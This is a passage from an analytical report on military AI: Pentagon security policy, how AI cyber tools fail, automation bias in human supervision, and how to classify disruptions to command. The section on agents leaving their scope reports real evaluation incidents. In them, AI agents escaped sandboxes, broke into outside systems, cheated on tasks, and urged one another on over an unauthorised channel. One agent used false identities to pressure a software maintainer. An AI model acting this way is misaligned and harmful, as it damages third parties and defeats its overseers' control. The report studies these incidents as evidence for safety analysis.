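As of November 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a policy or report under section 1512 or a framework under section 1513. These documents may exist, since the law requires the report to go to the committees but doesn't require its publication.

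Congress wanted the section 1513 framework to extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they protect sensitive data. CMMC has since become less stable. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase, which would have introduced outside assessments from November, because it considered the burden on small firms too heavy. Contractors must still assess themselves, according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes.

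A related software instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, treats AI-written code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Components from outside suppliers need a risk assessment that covers possible foreign influence (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*). These rules would help against supply-chain attacks and make some poisoning easier to trace. But they mostly govern how the department builds software, and press accounts don't describe them as implementing section 1512.

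The instruction refers to an existing guide for its AI security requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That guide, the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), is five months older than the act. Vincent's *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (2026) reported new training plans in November, whereas section 1512 specifically requires staff to learn to spot weaknesses unique to AI.

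Legislators have since proposed further measures. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require large AI contractors to report security incidents. The House subcommittee's draft in *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House Armed Services Committee) also has sections numbered 1512 and 1513, but they cover the rapid deployment of AI models and policy on autonomous systems.

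## How do AI tools for cyber operations fail?

Armed forces increasingly use AI to defend their own networks and to attack others. A detection tool, which warns staff about suspicious network activity, can miss an attack or raise more false alarms than staff can handle. A response tool, which automatically blocks accounts or disconnects machines, can cut off the force's own headquarters. An agent that carries out authorised tests or attacks can act outside its scope (the approved systems and methods).

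The US Army is working on all of these uses. Army Cyber Command began building agents in April 2026 for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that they would help to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He said that a person checks all their work for now. TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs* adds that agents already help hunt for intruders.

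### Missed attacks and false alarms

Some intrusion detectors look for signs of known attacks, such as a file left behind in earlier break-ins, and miss methods that nobody has recorded. Others learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. These can catch a new method, but an intruder who logs in with a stolen password during its owner's usual hours may look normal. If the intruder was already inside the network while the tool was learning, the tool may treat the intruder's traffic as normal too.

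Normal network activity is also hard to define in a headquarters. When a division goes to war, it moves, connects allied units, switches to satellite links and sends far more video. This distribution shift could produce the most false alarms in the first days of a war, when the enemy has the most reason to attack.

The Army's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 percent, an Army official said in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. If this means 90 percent of individual malicious actions, an intruder who takes ten of them will probably set off at least one alarm. If it means 90 percent of intrusions, one in ten goes unnoticed.

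Staff also need to know the false-alarm rate. If a network produces 10 million events a day and the tool wrongly flags one in every 1,000, staff will get 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. Real attacks are rare, so nearly all the alarms will be false. Staff will probably raise the tool's alarm threshold or skim the alarms, and both would cause them to miss more attacks.

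### A correct response that blinds the commander

Project Griffin, another Army effort, aims to build agents that take in data from network sensors and automatically carry out defensive actions. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) worried that vulnerable agents would give attackers more to attack. The Army is also still deciding which actions the agents may take. An agent can do serious damage even when nobody has attacked it and it correctly identifies an intruder.

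Suppose a division's supply staff use a file server. The defence software is allowed to instantly disconnect any infected machine that isn't on a list of essential ones. Last month, engineers moved the service that updates the common operating picture onto the same server because it had spare capacity, but nobody added the server to the list.

At 04:10 an intruder uses a stolen password to start a malicious program on the server that updates the division's map. The security software detects the program with 99 percent confidence and disconnects the server two seconds later. This keeps the attack from spreading, but every icon on the map stops moving. The map continues to show the last known positions without any warning about their age.

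A friendly reconnaissance company is driving north at 12 kilometres an hour. By 04:40 it is in a wood six kilometres beyond its icon on the map, which shows no friendly troops there. An artillery officer receives a report of vehicles in the wood, checks the map and orders fire.

The fault was the missing entry on the list, the error was the positions frozen at 04:10, the failure was the map that showed old positions as current, and the disruption was the order to shell a friendly company. The software's log would record a success, because the attack was real and the software acted on the right machine within two seconds. To find the command failure in that log, a reader would have to know what else the server carried.

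Whether to disconnect a server depends on the harm that could result from either choice, as well as on the detector's confidence that an attack is real. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *H* the harm an intruder would do and *C* the harm of losing the server. If disconnection prevents all of *H* but always causes *C*, it is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C/H*. For an ordinary file server, *C* might be 1 and *H* 20, so disconnection is worthwhile above 5 percent confidence. If the server carries the map during a battle, *C* might be 15, which raises the threshold to 75 percent if *H* stays at 20. *H* may also rise, which would lower the threshold, because an intruder could falsify the map. The detector estimates only *p*, so someone must also judge *H* and *C* from what the division is doing at the time.

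At 99 percent confidence, disconnecting the server may therefore have been right even during the battle, but the artillery officer still needed a warning that the map had frozen. Blocking the stolen account instead might also have stopped the intruder without freezing the map.

### How fast a defensive tool can spread a fault

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is a useful comparison, although no AI decision caused it. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its Windows customers a file of new attack patterns for its software to look for. According to the company's analysis, the new patterns required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. The software runs deep inside the operating system, so when it tried to read the missing input, the whole computer crashed.

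CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Withdrawing the file didn't repair machines that had already crashed, so technicians had to fix many of them by hand.

The fault spread so widely because the same software ran on all those machines, had deep access to them and received the update almost at once. A military defence tool could share these features. A bad update to its detection model might then cause it to disconnect the same kind of server at every headquarters within minutes, though separated networks and staged updates would slow this down. The damage could also be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because staff may not realise that a map has stopped updating.

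About 600 organisations connect to the main top-secret network for American intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer also warned that the effects of one AI system's actions could spread across this network unless agencies define what such systems may do, according to ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* (2026). Another official on the same panel said that agencies want systems that patch weaknesses as they appear, and that national security missions cannot tolerate outages. Those aims conflict because faster patching leaves less time to catch a faulty patch before it causes an outage.

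### Agents that leave their scope

A commander might authorise an agent to test the division's supply network, or to attack one enemy air defence system. The agent can exceed that authorisation by entering a system nobody approved, using a forbidden method or continuing after the job is done. The best public evidence comes from 2026, when several agents reached real systems during evaluations of their hacking skills, though none of these cases was a military deployment.

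In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that should have had no internet access and broke into Hugging Face, the library of AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly blames tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another over an unauthorised channel. Most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating. In their written reasoning, they wrongly assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it, so the extra intrusions did not raise their scores. One agent paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, but within six minutes another told it to go ahead.

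OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. One of its teams noticed the channel and some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the channel or its significance. They had the service rebuilt, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The 2019 note about the Minab school also never reached the people who needed it.

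Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the tests, the prompts had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search.

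The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 reasoned that it might be on the real internet but then concluded that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so their defences failed as well. Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational mistake than to a failure of the models' values. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a fourth case that the company found in September.

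Google and Meta have disclosed similar break-ins during tests by Irregular, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Irregular said that Meta's case involved the test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Incidents at different developers can therefore share a cause, and counting them separately would overstate the independent evidence about the models.

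### The British counts

In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports on 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
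| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt implied that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the ten runs are not independent events.

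Anthropic thought a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have prevented its own cases. Later research casts some doubt on whether this would work in general. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 often continued even after AISI told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed a run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, while three other models did so between 0 and 13 percent of the time. The choice of model clearly matters, but 83 percent is not the rate to expect on an ordinary task, because the replayed run had already gone wrong.

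### What carries over to military agents

A military agent will also face tasks it can't complete within its orders, and it may know less about its surroundings than an agent in a test. Suppose an enemy headquarters rents space in a data centre that also serves a hospital in a neutral country. If the agent mistakes the hospital's server for part of the headquarters, an order to stay in scope won't protect the server, because the agent has classified it as in scope. A technical block on every address outside an approved list would help, provided the list is correct.

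Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models, which its agents lacked, would have blocked what the agents did. An armed force would probably have to relax the same safeguards, because an agent that attacks enemy networks needs a model that doesn't refuse to attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that documents obtained by The Intercept show the US military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries.

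The rates from these evaluations don't carry over to military operations, because the evaluations rewarded agents for finding a hidden piece of data and no commander approved their steps. Army Cyber Command starts its agents on limited tasks in an isolated environment, and Eubank says that none "have strayed to this point". He may well be right, but no outside body has published a check of his claim, and a clean record is convincing only if the monitoring is good. AISI took about three days to notice its agents' actions, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case.

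### Software that AI wrote

AI also writes some of the software that headquarters use. In May 2025, an aviator asked for a tool to plan flights by submarine-hunting aircraft. Lavelle received the request at 9:04 a.m. and sent back a working application by 12:40 p.m. (*Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI*, 2025). The application had more than 5,000 lines of code, all written by AI. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need at least 25 hours, about seven times as long as the tool took to build. In February 2026, the Pentagon asked companies for AI coding tools that it could deploy across the department, according to MeriTalk.

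AI-written code often runs without error messages but gives wrong results in cases nobody tested. Suppose a model writes a planning tool that must give each crew 12 hours' rest between flights, and the code counts those hours from the scheduled landing instead of the actual one. The model also writes the tests, in which every aircraft lands on time, so the tool passes them all. When a crew lands three hours late, it gets only nine hours' rest, but the schedule still shows 12.

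AI tools can also write code that appears to work but has security weaknesses. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) had an early version of the GitHub Copilot coding assistant write 1,689 programs for tasks where such weaknesses are common. About 40 percent were vulnerable. Today's models are far better at coding, so the current rate may be very different.

The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026), addresses several of these problems. It treats AI-written code as unverified and requires it to go through the same or similar reviews and security tests as code written by people, including checks for logical errors and "subtle bugs". The requirement also covers tests that an AI writes, so a careful reviewer might notice that no aircraft in the planning tool's tests lands late. Developers remain fully accountable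 for the result.

But the instruction's rule on human approval covers only security- or safety-critical functions. A team deciding which functions those are could easily overlook the code that puts a time on a map icon. The instruction also exempts software funded by research and prototype budgets until it enters acquisition or operational use. If a unit tries a prototype in an exercise and keeps using it afterwards, someone has to notice that the exemption has ended.

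The instruction also requires continuous monitoring of how AI-enabled systems perform in use. Practice may lag behind this requirement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The auditors checked the projects against a 2021 memo, and some projects were at an early stage.

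## Why do human supervisors miss failures?

Most of the systems described so far leave the last check to a person, such as the analyst who confirms a detection or the reviewer who approves AI-written code. That person can miss a failure because they trust the software too readily or pay less attention once it has been right for weeks. Someone who only watches a screen may also lose track of the battle and, over the years, forget how to do the work without the software.

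### Four ways to miss a failure

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. The analyst who passed on the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship made this kind of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert appeared. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, so the lack of a warning may have reassured them.

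Complacency is a decline in attention when a system is usually right. If an officer reviews 40 recommendations an hour and one in 200 is wrong, an error turns up about once every five hours. The other 199 checks change nothing, so skipping one to answer the phone is nearly always the sensible choice, which makes the habit hard to break. Richard and colleagues cite research in which operators watched a system less closely as it became more reliable and were then less ready to step in.

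People who only monitor a system tend to detect its failures later than people who do the task themselves. They can also lose situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. For example, an officer who plots every report by hand may notice that a battalion has had no fuel since morning, while one who watches software update the map may see only a blue icon in the right place. If the software fails, the second officer has to work out the battalion's condition before deciding anything.

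Skill decay takes a long time. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, argues that relying on AI can erode cognitive skills until they are too difficult to regain when needed. He doesn't measure how quickly this happens to command skills. If he is right, the fallback mode is weaker, because a headquarters could have paper maps but nobody left who can run a battle from them. Younger officers may never have learned how, and the gap would go unnoticed as long as the software worked.

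### What a supervisor needs

According to Richard and colleagues, a supervisor needs an accurate idea of what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where its limits are. The supervisor also needs the authority and enough time to intervene before harm occurs.

A supervisor's understanding of an agent can go out of date, and one-off training can't fix this. An officer who learned in June how an agent behaves may be wrong about it by August, because the agent has kept adding to its memory.

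Supervisors can have less authority in practice than the rules give them. A duty officer may have the right to reject any recommendation, but if approving one takes a single click and rejecting it means writing an explanation for a colonel, the officer will probably reject very few. Rejecting individual recommendations is also of limited use if the officer suspects the whole system and only an engineer in another city can switch it off.

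Time is the easiest of these conditions to check. Two officers who share 80 recommendations an hour have 90 seconds for each one if they have no other duties. If each officer spends 20 minutes of the hour on the radio and in briefings, they have 60 seconds. Recommendations also arrive in bursts. If 40 of the 80 come within 15 minutes, the officers have 45 seconds for each of those, even without interruptions.

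A proper check could easily take four minutes if it means opening the original video, looking up the age of the target record and searching the no-strike list. With no other duties, the two officers could fully check 30 recommendations an hour. Checking all 80 would take 320 minutes of work every hour, which would require six people.

The officers could instead glance at each recommendation for 15 seconds, which would take 20 minutes in total, and spend the remaining 100 minutes on 25 full checks. If four of the 80 recommendations had errors that only a full check would reveal, and the officers chose the 25 at random, they would catch 1.25 of the four on average. They would catch more if they knew which recommendations were most likely to be wrong. The software's confidence scores may not help them choose, because a poorly calibrated system may give very high scores to its worst mistakes.

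Richard and colleagues describe a system in which the number of items each officer monitors depends on the software's output, not the size of the staff. Officers therefore have the least time per item when the fighting is most intense. Experience only partly compensates. In the studies of remote supervision they cite, available time was one of the strongest predictors of how well people took over control, often stronger than experience. A headquarters could cap the software at 30 recommendations an hour, but it would lose much of the speed it bought the software for.

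### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

One answer is what human-factors researchers call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance while it works but makes performance worse when it fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend against its critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

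The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given job or took over a later stage of the work. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no relationship.

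| Result | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows support the lumberjack effect. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Five experiments suggested a loss of situation awareness, four suggested no effect and two suggested an improvement.

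The trade-off was much sharper in experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that also helps choose an action. In these experiments, the scores were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The scores are imprecise because they come from at most six experiments. They still matter for military decision support, because a tool that ranks strike options for an officer is helping to choose the action.

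*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight experiment that compared full automation with a version in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled weapon release than when the system was fully automated.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and critics doubt that the findings apply to professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the effect with expert operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. More automation did not make the operators worse at handling a failure, and their measured situation awareness improved. In a separate reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ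 in kind from simple ones, so experimental data can't reliably predict how people will perform in them. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe) also found benefits in a complex control task. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear study tested the wrong failure, because a valve in the plant stuck while the software supporting the operators kept working. The study also did not measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. But Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect extends to complex workplaces.

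Both kinds of failure occur in a headquarters. If a bridge collapses while the planning tool is working, the nuclear study gives some reason to expect that the tool won't make the staff worse at coping. If the tool itself breaks down, the meta-analysis is more relevant. Neither provides more than a little evidence about a tool that keeps running and produces a plausible but wrong plan, because participants whose automation stops know they have to take over.

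### Who follows bad advice?

In two linked experiments, people identified aircraft with help from an adviser. The larger one, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), had about 9,000 adult participants in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised five times. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received randomly right or wrong advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then change their answer.

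People's reliance on AI advice rose and then fell as their background in AI increased. Those with the least background changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, those in the middle 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge produces overconfidence in AI, and more knowledge corrects it. The 16 percent figure is the least certain because few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

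Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
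| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Received correct AI advice but did not switch | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Predicted rate of following the advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the last row are about twice those in the second because the advice was correct in about half of the trials, leaving no wrong advice to follow. The last row is more useful for a headquarters. By that measure, even the cadets would follow about one wrong recommendation in twelve.

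Kahn and colleagues treat the 45 percent as algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from a machine, but the figure probably overstates how often people reject good advice. They report counting only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet 702 people completing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce 1,560 trials with AI advice in total, close to the 1,592 in the table. The "rejections" therefore seem to include people who sensibly kept a first answer that was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

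The experiment may underestimate how often people in a real headquarters follow wrong advice. Every participant had to answer before the advice appeared, but an analyst whose screen already shows a yellow box around a vehicle never gets to form an independent opinion first. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, and nobody's life depended on the answers. On the other hand, an analyst usually has more than ten seconds and far more practice.

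Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, write that people in high-stakes work accept demonstrably wrong recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time. They take this range from other research, and it is far higher than the rates in the aircraft experiment, even for civilians.

The adviser in these experiments gave only a label, "friendly" or "enemy". A language model can add a page of fluent reasons, which may persuade more people. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a staff would treat a chatbot's intelligence summary.

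### Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

Officials often respond to worries about military AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) also treats human verification as central and proposes making it mandatory for lethal actions. But it does not rely on human verification alone, and also recommends clear procedures, reviews after each operation and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure.

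In a Military Times opinion article, Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, calls a human whose only job is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure". His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It often halted with uninformative error messages, and operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens of times a day. When the software really did malfunction, they pressed the same key. Six patients received overdoses and three died. These operators approved by habit because they had learned to ignore an unreliable machine's warnings, but people also approve by habit when a reliable machine makes them complacent.

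Patriot air defence batteries were involved in two friendly-fire accidents in 2003, including the loss of the British Tornado, that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn, who draw partly on the British defence ministry's accident summary, describe both human and machine failures. An automated decision aid made an error, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely. Retraining one crew would not have changed that practice. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an organisation using today's systems instructs staff, through its standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake is the organisation's rather than the operator's.

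Distrusting a system when it is correct can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew, they write, shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it. This reading is less certain because track numbers may have been mixed up.

Pfaff goes further than Dickerson, drawing on a book by John Zerilli and others to argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. On this view, less reliable systems are typically safer because they keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that supports part of this argument, in which people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

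A system can be harder to supervise and still cause less harm. If a tool is wrong 10 percent of the time and alert reviewers catch 80 percent of its errors, two wrong recommendations in every 100 get through. If a better tool is wrong 1 percent of the time and its bored reviewers catch only 20 percent of the errors, an average of 0.8 in every 100 get through. Even if those reviewers caught none, the average would be only one.

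The more reliable tool becomes more dangerous if the headquarters responds by using it more. If the staff accept 500 of its recommendations in the time they would have spent on 100 from the less reliable tool, four errors get through instead of two. They may also stop practising how to do the work manually. Pfaff's warning therefore applies most strongly when an armed force uses greater reliability to justify raising output or cutting staff.

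An approval rate doesn't show whether supervision is working. Richard and colleagues point out that approvals rise both when a system improves and when approving becomes routine, so a rate of 99 percent could reflect an excellent tool or an inattentive officer. Recording which recommendations officers reject, and why, is more informative. The cadets' results suggest that people who can check the evidence themselves reject most of the bad advice they receive, though the critics are right that a person's presence proves very little.

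### What training, displays and explanations change

Training may help, though the evidence is indirect. The cadets were less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice, and Kahn and colleagues think their military and AI education may be the reason. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for AI background, which had no significant effect of its own in that analysis. The reason may instead have been the cadets' selection, their discipline or how seriously they took the task.

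The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still being tested. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Telling trained staff how well a tool has performed in conditions like theirs may therefore help. A short introductory course could backfire if it moves people from no knowledge to a little, since reliance peaked in the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's scale.

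In the research that Richard and colleagues review, displays that show what the automation is doing and why tend to improve situation awareness and performance, but some add to the operator's mental workload. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that such displays helped when the automation controlled single components of a system, but found no such benefit in an experiment where it carried out whole procedures. They advise caution about applying the transparency principle to agent-like automation, the kind that armed forces are now buying.

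Explanations can even make over-reliance worse. Suppose a detector labels a crane truck as a rocket launcher and adds that the vehicle is long and has a raised arm at the rear. Both details are accurate, but they fit a crane truck as well as a rocket launcher. The explanation gives the officer a reason to believe the label but no new way to test it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically and verify the output independently. Here, the display could show the original, unlabeled frame and prompt the officer to identify the vehicle before revealing the software's answer.

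Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders write down the reasoning behind their decisions, that staffs practise challenging them, and that headquarters keep a manual fallback. These measures address the right problems, but they all take time. If the two officers who receive 80 recommendations an hour spent only two minutes explaining each decision, the writing alone would take 160 minutes every hour, and they have 120 between them.

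## How can a disruption to command be classified and assessed?

When a headquarters discovers that its map was wrong or that an order went out late, it has to decide what kind of failure occurred and how urgently to deal with it. There seems to be no single agreed classification. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main challenges in their field and call for standard classes of failure and severity. Wood and colleagues classify military AI systems by use, such as intelligence processing or logistics, but they don't classify failures or claim that their list is complete. A legal definition of an AI incident mainly determines what an organisation has to report.

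Staff can sort disruptions by their origin, by the function of command they affect, or by their effect. An invented case shows how these classifications differ. An AI agent maintains a naval task group's map of the surrounding sea. At 09:00 an allied aircraft reports an enemy missile boat anchored in a bay and then flies home. The boat leaves at 09:30. The allied data link resends the aircraft's last report every ten minutes, and the agent's software records the time it receives each copy as the time of the sighting. At 11:00 the map still shows the boat in the bay, labelled as seen within the last ten minutes. The commander sends the group's only helicopter to watch the bay and takes the ships through a channel to the east. By then the boat could be 45 nautical miles from the bay if it has travelled at 30 knots.

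### Origin and function

*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) classifies failures by both origin and function. The study, a project by five master's students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, covers software that helps crews defend against aircraft and missiles. Its four origins are a breakdown in a system or in its links to others, a mistake in the AI's programming, an enemy attack, and a problem between the operator and the machine. It divides an engagement into four functions: sensing, communicating (including the choice of a course of action), engaging, and checking whether the target was destroyed.

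The students listed 30 safety concerns across these functions and gave 24 of them more than one possible origin. For example, the system could mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat because of its programming, its operator or an attack. Origin is therefore a poor basis for counting failures, but it helps a headquarters decide whether to call a programmer, a trainer or a cyber team.

The stale track belongs under sensing because the mistake occurred in tracking. Its origin is partly the link between two systems and partly the programming. The staff can't rule out an attack until someone investigates, because an enemy inside the link could also replay old reports. The harm occurred in a different function, when the commander planned the route, so a useful record would list both functions.

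Cruz and colleagues then worked through three scenarios. In one, a missile that may carry a nuclear warhead is heading for the United States, and the AI and the crew's procedures recommend different responses. They list 13 failure modes: six concern the AI, such as a late recommendation, six concern people, training or procedures, and one is the conflict between the two recommendations. About half of these failures could therefore occur even if the software were perfect.

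In another scenario, a destroyer's software has detected many harmless drone swarms, so it doesn't recognise a smaller swarm as an attack. In the last scenario, set at a forward base, AI systems at two levels of command make contradictory recommendations and an enemy attack gets through.

The proposed remedies include setting time limits for the AI's recommendations, regularly revising the crew's procedures, and updating the training data monthly. Monthly updates could make the destroyer's problem worse if each month brought only more harmless swarms. The students based the scenarios on published work and their own experience, not on records of real failures, and they wrote before armed forces began buying language-model agents. Their tables are a good checklist but can't show how often the problems they list occur.

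Pan and colleagues sort AI failures by level instead. A failure can lie in a technical component, in an agent's working loop, in the agent's conduct (for example, when it exceeds its authority), or in the network of agents and its governance. The software's wrong timestamp is a component failure. The agent also relied on old information without checking it, which is a failure of its working loop. Pan and colleagues accept that one incident can span several levels, and place this summer's cyber evaluation incidents on all four.

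### Effect on command

A commander usually cares most about the effect of a disruption. Richard and colleagues use eight criteria of effective command, from information to coordinated action. The table applies them to the task group.

| Criterion | What it covers | The stale track |
|---|---|---|
| Information quality | Accuracy, completeness and relevance of the picture | The boat's position is wrong |
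| Situational awareness | Accuracy and currency of the commander's understanding | The commander believes the boat is still in the bay |
| Understanding | Correct reading of what the situation implies | The commander concludes that the eastern channel is safe |
| Shared awareness | Consistency between watches, levels of command and partners | No loss, because every ship sees the same wrong icon |
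| Decision quality | Whether decisions are appropriate and correct | The helicopter watches an empty bay |
| Decision timeliness | Whether decisions come in time | No loss, because the commander decides at once |
| Synchronisation | Coordination of actions and resources | The helicopter is away when the ships need it |
| Calibrated trust and oversight | Whether reliance matches performance, so that operators can override | Officers trust a false timestamp |

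The task group does well on shared awareness, although the information its ships share is false. An exercise that measured only consistency between ships would have missed this failure. Counting the affected rows wouldn't measure the failure's size, because most of them follow from the wrong position in the first row.

Richard and colleagues also use three dimensions from the command researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes: who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Alberts and Hayes designed them to describe how a force organises command, not to classify failures, but they help explain why nobody caught this one. The agent decided which tracks needed another look, and it sent no query about the boat because the track seemed fresh. Two machines exchanged the report. In the past, a watch officer might have telephoned the allied headquarters and learned that the aircraft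 had landed. The task group didn't know that the sighting was two hours old, although the allies did.

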